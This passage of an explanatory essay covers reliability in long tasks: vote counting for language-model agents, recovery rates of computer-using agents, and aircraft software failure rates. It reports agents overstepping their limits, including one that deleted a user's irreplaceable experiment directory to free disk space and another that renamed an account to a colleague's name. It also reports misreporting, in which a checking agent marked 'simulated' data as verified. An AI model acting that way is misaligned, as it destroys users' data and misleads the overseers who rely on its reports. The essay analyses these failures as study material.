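rounded up. The hazard at step t is then below 1/(9,801 × t²), and the sum of all the hazards is below 0.017%. The system has a better than 99.98% chance of never making an error, although it never stops. The lead is 9 at the millionth step and 12 at the billionth.

The lead has to grow fast enough to keep an error from eventually becoming certain. If the second 2 in the formula were a 1, the hazard would shrink only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. Even then, the chance of an error would stay below one half for more than 10^2,000 steps, so the difference has no practical importance.

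This result depends on three assumptions. The number of votes per step must grow without limit, so the system must either keep slowing down or keep adding parallel calls. The chance p must stay a fixed margin above one half at every step. The program that counts the votes must also never fail, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of recording the wrong winner would again give the hazard a positive minimum, and no lead in votes could compensate for it.

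### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Whether voting works depends on how errors are spread across steps, as well as on their average rate. If the model has a 0.1% chance of an error at every step, a lead of 3 solves the puzzle 99.9% of the time. If it instead always gives the same wrong answer at one step in 1,000 and never makes an error elsewhere, the average rate is the same, but about 1,000 of the puzzle's million steps will go wrong however many votes MAKER takes. The formula applies to each step with that step's own p, so the right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step.

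Asking the model for the same steps twice can distinguish these possibilities. Meyerson and colleagues did so for 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none at which the model was wrong both times. That rules out the extreme case above, but there could still be up to about three consistently wrong steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle. The full run is much stronger evidence, because after the third round of votes the number of undecided steps fell roughly exponentially, as the formula predicts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found that models' failures on a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

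Still, the errors were not spread evenly. If all steps were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps in the run. Without strict rules for discarding answers, this happened at many more steps, and discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of these cases. At step 10,241, MAKER needed 18 votes. Under the voting rule, at least eight of them must have been wrong, which is practically impossible at an error rate of one in 1,000. In the printed examples of wrong answers to this step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 onto a stack whose top disk was disk 2. MAKER counted these answers because they had the right format and contained all 20 disks. They placed disk 13 at different positions in the stack, which split the wrong vote. If all the wrong votes had agreed, a right answer with a 55% chance per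 vote would have won only about 65% of the time.

If the right answer is less likely than a wrong one, more votes make things worse:

| Chance that one vote is right | Right answer wins, lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 1.7% |

With a lead of 3, a single step of the last kind would limit the whole task's chance of success to 23%, even if every other step were perfect. If such steps kept coming up in an endless task, a growing lead would push the chance of failing at each one towards 100%.

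Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They made one call per move, put the strategy in the prompt and required a lead of 3, though they didn't discard suspicious answers. These are their success rates for GPT-5.2:

| Pieces in each row | Moves | No voting | Lead of 3 | Lookahead |
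|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting nearly always solves the puzzle with 16 pieces but never the shorter one with 15, so length isn't the problem. With 15 pieces, the model is wrong more than half the time at a few positions. Pushkin and Abbé found no such positions in the Towers of Hanoi. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step with up to 12 disks, which helps to explain why voting worked so well there.

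The last column shows their remedy. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the votes come from these plans. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. But the remedy is used only if the first votes disagree. If the model gave the same wrong answer on a step 95% of the time, all 15 first votes would agree on it 46% of the time. Mixing several models might help with such steps, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggle at different positions.

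### Repeated errors outside puzzles

Models often repeat their errors on less artificial tasks. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of models that plan workflows, reports that when a wrong plan won the vote, the same wrong plan won again in an independent run on 24 of 25 tasks. That figure is for one small model, and it was much lower for some other combinations of model and method. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one made no detectable difference to the errors for the worst-represented group.

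Different models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority vote was wrong, at least one model had usually chosen the right answer.

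Sometimes a shared cause affects every vote on a step. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a hidden state that occurs with a fixed probability and changes every voter's error rate. Suppose such a state, perhaps a corrupted prompt, occurs at one step in a million and makes each vote wrong 90% of the time. The risk of error per step then stays near one in a million, however large a lead the vote requires, and the chance of an error somewhere in the 20-disk puzzle is about 65%. If the state raised the error rate only to 40%, enough votes would still overcome it. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that shared causes keep the risk above some positive minimum exactly when they can make the voters less accurate than chance.

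### Tasks with unknown steps

MAKER's designers gave it a plan by including in the prompt a rule that determines every move. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the result in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), as the execution of a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of instructions.

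Because the plan was known, they also had the right answer to every step, so they could measure p before the run and choose k accordingly. For a task such as running a business, nobody has a list of the steps or their answers, and two good answers to the same step may not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues began to address this with multiplication. Agents split each problem into smaller ones themselves and voted on how to split it. The system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. These are short tasks with definite answers, so the results don't show how well the method works on problems that are hard to divide.

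No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the full 20-disk puzzle. A rerun would be useful, but it would cover the same million positions, so another success would provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Acting before the vote

Voting can stop an error only if nothing irreversible happens before the vote ends. MAKER's agents propose moves, and a rejected proposal has no effect. An assistant could work the same way, with several agents proposing what to do about an email and a separate program carrying out the winning proposal. If each agent sent its own reply before the vote, the vote could not undo the wrong replies.

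Voting makes the final answers more reliable, but it also makes harm more likely when agents can act while they work out an answer, because it requires more calls. Suppose that each call has a one-in-a-million chance of doing irreversible harm, for example because the agent runs a destructive command while looking for information. Over 1,048,575 steps, the chance of such harm is 65% with one call per step and 96% with three.

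Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work into tiny steps could make agents safer, because each agent sees little, can do little and is easy to audit. This is plausible for agents that only return a short answer. But a small step, such as approving a payment or deleting a file, can still be harmful, and an agent that sees only its own step may not know enough to recognise the harm. If every agent lacks the same information, they may all vote for the harmful step.

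## Computer-using agents: how far recovery from mistakes helps

An agent that works in a browser, a command line or an office program usually carries out each action as soon as it has chosen one, without a vote beforehand. It will make mistakes, so how long it can run safely depends on how often it repairs them before they do permanent harm. Good recovery can make an agent last several times longer, even where eventual failure remains certain.

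### What recovery adds

The three-state model of Wang and colleagues, which earlier gave an upper limit on the time to failure, also shows how much recovery helps. At each step, an error contaminates a clean agent's plan, memory or files with probability q. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r and fails irreversibly with probability b.

Let C be the average number of steps to failure for a clean agent, and X the average for a contaminated one. A clean agent works for 1/q steps on average before an error contaminates it, so

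C = 1/q + X

A contaminated agent takes one step, after which it is clean with probability r and still contaminated with probability 1 − r − b:

X = 1 + rC + (1 − r − b)X

Putting the first equation into the second gives X = 1/b + r/(qb), and therefore

C = 1/q + 1/b + r/(qb)

Without recovery, the agent waits 1/q steps for an error and then 1/b steps for the harm. The last term is what recovery adds. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, as before, the results are:

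| Recovery rate r | Average number of errors up to failure | Average steps to failure | Survival after 100 steps | Survival after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53 | 11% | Practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 220 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 387 | 77% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 687 | 87% | 23% |

The second column is 1 + r/b, because each error ends in failure with probability b/(r + b). The last row shows the most that recovery can help here, since r + b cannot exceed one, and the agent still lasts only 687 steps on average.

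Doubling the recovery rate r from 0.25 to 0.5 lengthens the average run from 220 steps to 387. Halving b instead would lengthen it to 407 steps, and halving q would lengthen it to 420, so each of the three changes helps about as much as the others.

If b is zero, the model becomes the two-state chain that Miranda proposed for language models. With q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, the chance of being clean levels off at r/(q + r), or 89%, so success no longer decays geometrically. If b is one in a million, eventual failure is certain again, but it takes 9.3 million steps on average, so for most purposes the agent is as good as one that never fails.

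### How often agents recover

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The agents worked on 1,851 command-line tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Part of the collection forms a public benchmark called TRAVERSE. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. In 69.5% of the runs where a mistake was found, the agent never solved the task.

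This is a demanding measure of recovery, because the agent has to complete the whole task. A step counts as a mistake only if it takes the agent off every path that could still solve the task, so the figure excludes trivial slips. It also excludes the roughly 43% of failed runs that went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, used a more lenient measure. They counted an error as repaired once the agent had removed the immediate problem, whether or not it went on to complete the task. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the form. It noticed one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The results were:

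| Tasks | Model | Errors | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs and browsers (OSWorld) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% |
| Desktop programs and browsers (OSWorld) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Desktop programs and browsers (OSWorld) | Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% |
| Websites (Online-Mind2Web) | GPT-5 | 201 | 32.8% |

The low figure for websites may be partly due to the lack of screenshots in the records, which left the researchers with less evidence that a repair had worked. Newer models now outperform all four of those tested. They may also do better on this measure, as suggested by the 20-point gap between the two Claude models, which persisted when Duan and colleagues compared them on the same tasks.

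Repairing an error often doesn't save the task. When agents repaired all their errors, they completed 60.0% of tasks. When they repaired only some, they completed 18.0%, no better than the 20.6% they completed when they repaired none. A single remaining error may be enough to ruin the result.

Rahman and colleagues labeled agents' runs step by step, and their results show how much judging each step on its own can overstate recovery. On command-line tasks, 5.3% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, while 41.9% of the steps after a wrong one were correct. If those were the values of q and r, agents would be clean about 89% of the time. But agents solved the task in only 19% of the command-line runs in which they made a mistake. A step can be correct in itself and still build on an earlier error. In 84.1% of failed command-line and software runs, the last step looked correct.

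### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake or happens to find a way around it. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent's first mistake went unacknowledged 38.5% of the time, according to the language models that read the transcripts. When no error message or other visible sign revealed the mistake, agents caught it in only about one run in seven.

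Good feedback can make up for an agent's failure to notice its mistakes. On software repairs, agents' reasoning missed the mistake 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests showed them that something was wrong and passing tests confirmed the fix. On command-line tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but rarely fixed it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, though the tasks may also differ in difficulty.

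Agents often have the information they need to catch a mistake but don't use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the final failure, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

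We can't estimate r from these figures, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that noticed and corrected its error may well have succeeded, which would have kept it out of the sample. The labels also come from a single language model, Claude, and people didn't check them systematically. The study is better evidence about what kind of help might work. Claude judged that an independent checker that read the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of the runs. It judged that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95, mostly because the error was already in the plan or the instructions and the agent would have repeated it.

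### Some errors last much longer than others

The three-state model gives a contaminated agent the same chance of recovery at every step, but some real errors are much harder to repair than others. In the study by Duan and colleagues, half of the repairs on desktop tasks took two steps or fewer. That fits r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, since 51% of errors would then end within two steps. But the longest repair took 78 steps, and at those rates the chance of an error lasting that long is less than one in 100 billion.

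An average recovery rate can hide this difference. On desktop tasks, agents had not repaired 45% of their errors by the end of the run. Suppose 45% of an agent's errors are of a kind it never repairs, and it repairs the rest immediately. With q = 0.03, its first lasting error comes after about 74 steps on average. How quickly it repairs the other errors does not affect that average.

Outside help is therefore most useful for the errors that an agent won't repair alone. Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. On average, it identified 59% to 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the model. They didn't test whether stepping in at those moments would have saved the task.

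### Errors that lead to more errors

An error can also make further errors more likely. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time on software tasks and 5.3% of the time on command-line tasks. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%.

Some of this increase may come from a mix of easy and hard runs. Suppose 5% of all steps belong to hard runs, where each step has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the rest belong to easy runs, where each step has a 1% chance. Even if errors within a run are independent, a step would be wrong 46% of the time after a wrong step and only 2% of the time after a correct one.

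Stronger evidence comes from studies that account for differences in task difficulty. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated runs of the same model on the same task. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of actions, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next action. They also describe an experiment by Akshit Sinha and others, who gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task and then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models became less accurate on later steps. Because the experimenters inserted the errors, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop.

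Recovery may have the opposite effect. In the study by Duan and colleagues, agents that had repaired one error repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Agents may be reusing what they have just learned, but a first repair also shows that the error type is repairable, so we would expect a high same-type rate even if they had learned nothing.

### When success falls faster than geometric decay

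If errors lead to more errors, success might fall faster on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report such a decline in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks that would each take a person between a few minutes and more than two hours. They treated a long task as roughly equivalent to four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts that it would solve 0.758^4, or about 33%, of the long ones. It solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo fell even further below the prediction on medium-length tasks, solving 12.1% instead of 28.6%.

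By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than geometric decay predicts, so the pattern isn't general. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 84.8% of them, against a prediction of about 74%. Average success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks (52.1%) than on the long ones (50.5%). A long task in this collection takes a person at least six times as long as a short one, and if the calculation uses a factor of six instead of four, all ten models do better than predicted.

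Errors that persist once an agent has made them can't by themselves produce the faster declines, though Khanal and colleagues explain the declines this way. Suppose a long task has four equal parts, and an agent that is clean (has no uncorrected errors) at the start of a part has probability p of being clean at its end. An agent that starts the task clean then has probability p^4 of being clean at the end of every part. It could also make an error in one part and recover in a later one, so its total chance of finishing clean is at least p^4. This holds however persistent errors are and however many more they cause. For success to fall faster than that, clean agents must also face a higher risk of error later in the task, perhaps because the record they have to read keeps growing, or the longer tasks must be harder in some other way.

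### How quickly a risky situation turns into harm

How much an agent gains from recovery depends on how soon harm follows, which varies greatly between tasks. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks in 357 runs. They gave each step a risk level based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its action could be undone. For example, an agent that has just read sensitive customer records is at mild risk, and if it then sends an email, that counts as a violation.

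| Tasks | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps, from mild risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if a violation within five steps is at least about 85% likely. They found such states only in communication tasks. The figures in the last column come from Markov chains they fitted to the runs, not from a direct count.

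The 85% figure probably overstates real harm. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an email with all the private details removed still counts as a violation. Communication tasks often require the agent to send something, so an agent that does its job properly may break the rule as defined. The model also implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from its design. In the model, exposure to data and tools can never go down, so an agent can't recover by reducing either, and a violation always remains possible.

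The type of task may account for nearly all of the warning system's success. In a test set of 72 runs, the system detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would get the same two figures if the test set had the same mix of tasks and violations as the whole collection, which is how the researchers divided the runs.

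The three-state model shows what the difference between tasks means for recovery. An 85% chance of harm within five steps corresponds to b of about 0.3 per step, and a 5% chance to about 0.01. (Reading customer records need not be an error, so this is only an illustration.) With q = 0.03:

| Chance of harm per contaminated step | Average steps to failure without recovery | With r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
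| 0.3 | 37 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 133 | 967 |

The same ability to recover makes the agent last about seven times as long when harm comes slowly, but less than twice as long when it comes quickly. An agent that sends emails has little time to correct itself, so its operator gains more from a check before each email than from better recovery afterwards.

### Why restoring an agent does not undo its actions

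Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to another colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They count 98 actions by the agent, of which only two, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside it. An operator could restore the agent to its state before the mistake and let it try again, but the account would still have the wrong name and the other colleague would still have the message.

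Restoring a saved state resets the agent's memory and the files on machines that the operator controls. It doesn't undo a sent email or a payment, because those are stored on the recipient's server and in the bank's records. The restored agent may also have no record of a payment and make it again. Ordinary programs avoid this by attaching the same identifying key to every repeat of a request, so that the bank can discard duplicates. But a language model writes each request afresh, and if the wording or details change, a key derived from the new request may not match the original key.

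Duplicate actions of this kind are common in tests. Wang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which retrying an action after its confirmation was lost duplicated it in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a key to every request that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Some actions can be reversed later. A bank can refund a payment, though the refund may also go wrong. A follow-up email can correct a false statement, but it can't make the recipient forget a customer's medical history. Such a disclosure is a violation as soon as it happens, so b can fall only if something stops the agent before the action takes effect.

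One way to do this is to delay the agent's actions. Suppose that outgoing emails wait in an outbox for ten steps, and that at each step the agent has a 25% chance of noticing a harmful one. It would miss only 0.75^10, or 5.6%, of them. But if agents never notice 38.5% of their mistakes, as in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, at least that share of harmful emails would go out however long the delay, unless someone or something else caught them.

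An agent can also attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to judge attempts, and using it to choose among five raised the success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. As with voting, this is safe only if the rejected attempts have no lasting effects, as in a closed test environment.

### Solved tasks that contain a violation

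An agent can also do irreversible harm in a run that counts as a success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that was building software when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment with weeks of computation. The agent then finished the job and received full marks.

The agent overcame the lack of disk space and could continue the task, but the run had permanently failed the requirement not to destroy the user's data once the directory was gone. The three-state model therefore needs separate values of q, r and b for each requirement, since the recovery rate can be high for the task and zero for the data.

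Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions in all their runs, including the successful ones, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. About 49 were irreversible. If each of those happened in a different run, the agent did permanent damage in roughly one run in 50. At that rate, an operator who started 100 similar runs would have about an 86% chance of at least one such action, even if the agent solved every task.

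## Aircraft software: one unknown fault shared by every copy

Unsafe actions by computer-using agents are frequent enough to count, but catastrophic failures of aircraft software have to be so rare that nobody can measure their rate before the aircraft enters service. Every aircraft of a type runs the same program, so a fault in one copy is in all of them. To predict how long the software will run safely, engineers have to average over the possible values of its unknown failure rate.

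### One in a billion per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the total operating life of all aircraft of the type. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

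The figure goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, so they allowed those systems one catastrophe per ten million flight hours. They assumed the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of that allowance. This is a risk budget like the delivery vehicle's, except that it resets every hour.

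Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the target to a whole fleet. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. That implies about 100 million flight hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. If all 100 failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the same fleet would have ten catastrophes on average. However, the FAA does not treat its figures as accident-rate goals, and manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

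### Why testing cannot establish the rate

Software doesn't wear out. Any fault is present from the first day, and the program fails when a flight happens to produce an input that triggers it. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treated these inputs as random and calculated how long engineers would have to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight:

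| Copies tested at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The FAA's limit is ten times less strict because it applies per hour, but 95% confidence would still take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one copy. Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real time.

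Engineers could instead fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

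They also calculate what an observer should expect after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. If the observer began with no information about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that the software will run for as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. An observer with favourable prior beliefs can, in the simplest case, add b hours to t₀, as if the software had already run that long. To have an even chance of a million hours after a test of 1,000 hours, the observer must start with b = 999,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief.

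### Survival when the rate is unknown

Suppose engineers know that a program fails once in a million uses. Its chance of surviving ten million uses is about 0.005%. Now suppose they know only that programs like this one fail once in a million uses on average, and that some are better than others. A Beta(1, 999,999) distribution describes one such spread of rates. Its mean is one in a million, and its density at rate p is b(1 − p)^(b − 1), with b = 999,999. Averaging the chance of surviving N uses over all the possible rates gives

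S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N × b(1 − p)^(b − 1) dp = b/(b + N)

where p runs from 0 to 1. For ten million uses this is 9.1%, about 2,000 times the figure for the known rate.

Average survival is higher because a program with a very low rate is likely to survive, while one with a high rate can't do much worse than near-certain failure. For any mean rate, uncertainty about the rate can only raise average survival, since the graph of (1 − p)^N against p curves upwards. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites a paper by Strigini and David Wright whose title refers to "the paradoxical advantages of uncertainty".

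Among programs that have survived N uses, the hazard at the next use is 1/(1,000,000 + N). This hazard falls only because the worse programs drop out, as hard tasks drop out of the averages for language models. The sum of the hazards is infinite, so the probability of survival still approaches zero.

That changes if the program may have no relevant fault at all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has none and a 10% chance that it has a fault that causes one failure in 100,000 uses. The mean rate is again one in a million:

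| | Known rate | Unknown rate | 90% chance of no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after 1,000 uses | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Survival after 1 million uses | 37% | 50% | 90% |
| Survival after 10 million uses | 0.005% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Survival after 1 billion uses | Practically 0 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Average failures in 10 million uses, if nobody fixes the program | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, given at least one failure | 10 | 11 | 100 |

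Nobody could tell these cases apart over 1,000 uses. Over ten million uses, the cases still have the same average number of failures, but in the last column those failures are concentrated in the one program in ten that has the fault.

A shared program has the same effect on a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each had their own program, with an independent 10% chance of a fault, about 100 would be faulty, and at least one fault would be practically certain. If they share one program, there is a 90% chance that none is faulty and a 10% chance that all are. Sharing therefore makes it much more likely that nothing ever fails. But if something does fail, the airline has no sound aircraft to fall back on, and backup computers running the same program may fail on the same input.

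### How sure one must be that there is no fault

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this reasoning to explain how standards for writing software can support a claim about failure rates. They separate the chance that the software is faulty from the chance that it fails if it is faulty:

S(N) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − p)^N

where p is now the failure rate of faulty software. The second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a set of checks on the requirements, design and code that become stricter as the possible consequences get worse. Such checks don't measure a failure rate, but they can make it more likely that no fault exists. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to find out whether predictions based on this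 confidence are accurate.

Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others developed a way to combine confidence that there is no fault with a record of safe operation. An assessor has to supply only the initial probability that the software has no fault. If it does have one, the calculation assumes whatever failure rate makes the prediction worst. A high rate would probably have shown itself already, and a very low one would cause little trouble soon, so the worst rate lies in between. For a constant failure rate and a record without failures, the results are:

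| Initial probability of no fault | Failure-free hours needed to limit the next hour's risk to one in a billion | Guaranteed chance of running as long again | Guaranteed chance of running forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 278 million | 83% | 50% |
| 90% | 39 million | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 99.7% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 37,000 | 99.997% | 99.99% |

The last column is the same for every record length, because a fault could be so rare that the record provides almost no evidence about it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records that include failures and derives the same limit. After even one failure, the guaranteed chance of surviving a very long future drops to zero, because the software certainly had a fault.

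Only the last row requires an amount of testing that a manufacturer could do in advance. Ten copies could complete 37,000 hours in about five months, but the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure beforehand that the software has no fault. A good track record is unlikely to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 99% takes 98 comparable successes in a row, and reaching 99.99% takes 9,998. Someone would also have to show that each of those products met the target. A mathematical proof could provide more confidence, but only if it has no errors and its assumptions match the real aircraft.

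An operator can also build up confidence gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by Peter Bishop and others, proposes starting with a small deployment of driverless cars and expanding it as the safe record grows. If the initial probability of no fault is 90% and each stage is a tenth as long as the record so far, the risk of failure in each stage is at most 0.4%. Expanding in stages doesn't remove the 10% chance that the software has a fault, but fewer vehicles are on the road if the fault appears early.

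### Programs written by separate teams

To avoid depending on a single program, several teams can each write their own version, and the system can use the majority output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions, or about once in 100 million hours at one execution per second. Without independence, the risk could be as high as about 1% per hour. Testing can't show which figure is right, because a joint failure rate low enough to meet the target is also too low to measure.

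*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. It used less reliable programs, where joint failures were common enough to count. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases.

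Individually, six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line.

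Versions can fail together even if their programmers share no habits or training, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails independently on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they fail together on one in 10,000. Knight and Leveson's students named very similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

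Knight and Leveson tested only short programs written for a single problem. They concluded only that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, so it could still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Their 48 versions, written in three programming languages, failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as the cause of the shared faults they examined.

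Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single versions to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 (about two thirds) had no observed failures. The other 5,452 failed on about 416 cases each on average, slightly more than the average single version, so voting gave little protection when the members of a group shared a fault.

### When a clean record stops counting

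A long record without failures is evidence of a low failure rate only if the software and the way people use it stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into the rate for another. If a fault appears only at an extreme latitude, 100 million flight hours at other latitudes provide no evidence about it.

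Tests that are too alike cause a similar problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that passing more tests can even reduce an assessor's confidence in the software. Suppose the assessor is 99.9% sure that a program fails once in a million uses and that the tests are independent. The alternative is that it fails once in 1,000 uses, but the tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together. Ten million passes in a row have a 0.005% chance under the first explanation and a 99.9% chance under the second, so after seeing them the assessor should be about 96% sure of the second. This can't happen if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults, because fault-free software would pass every test.

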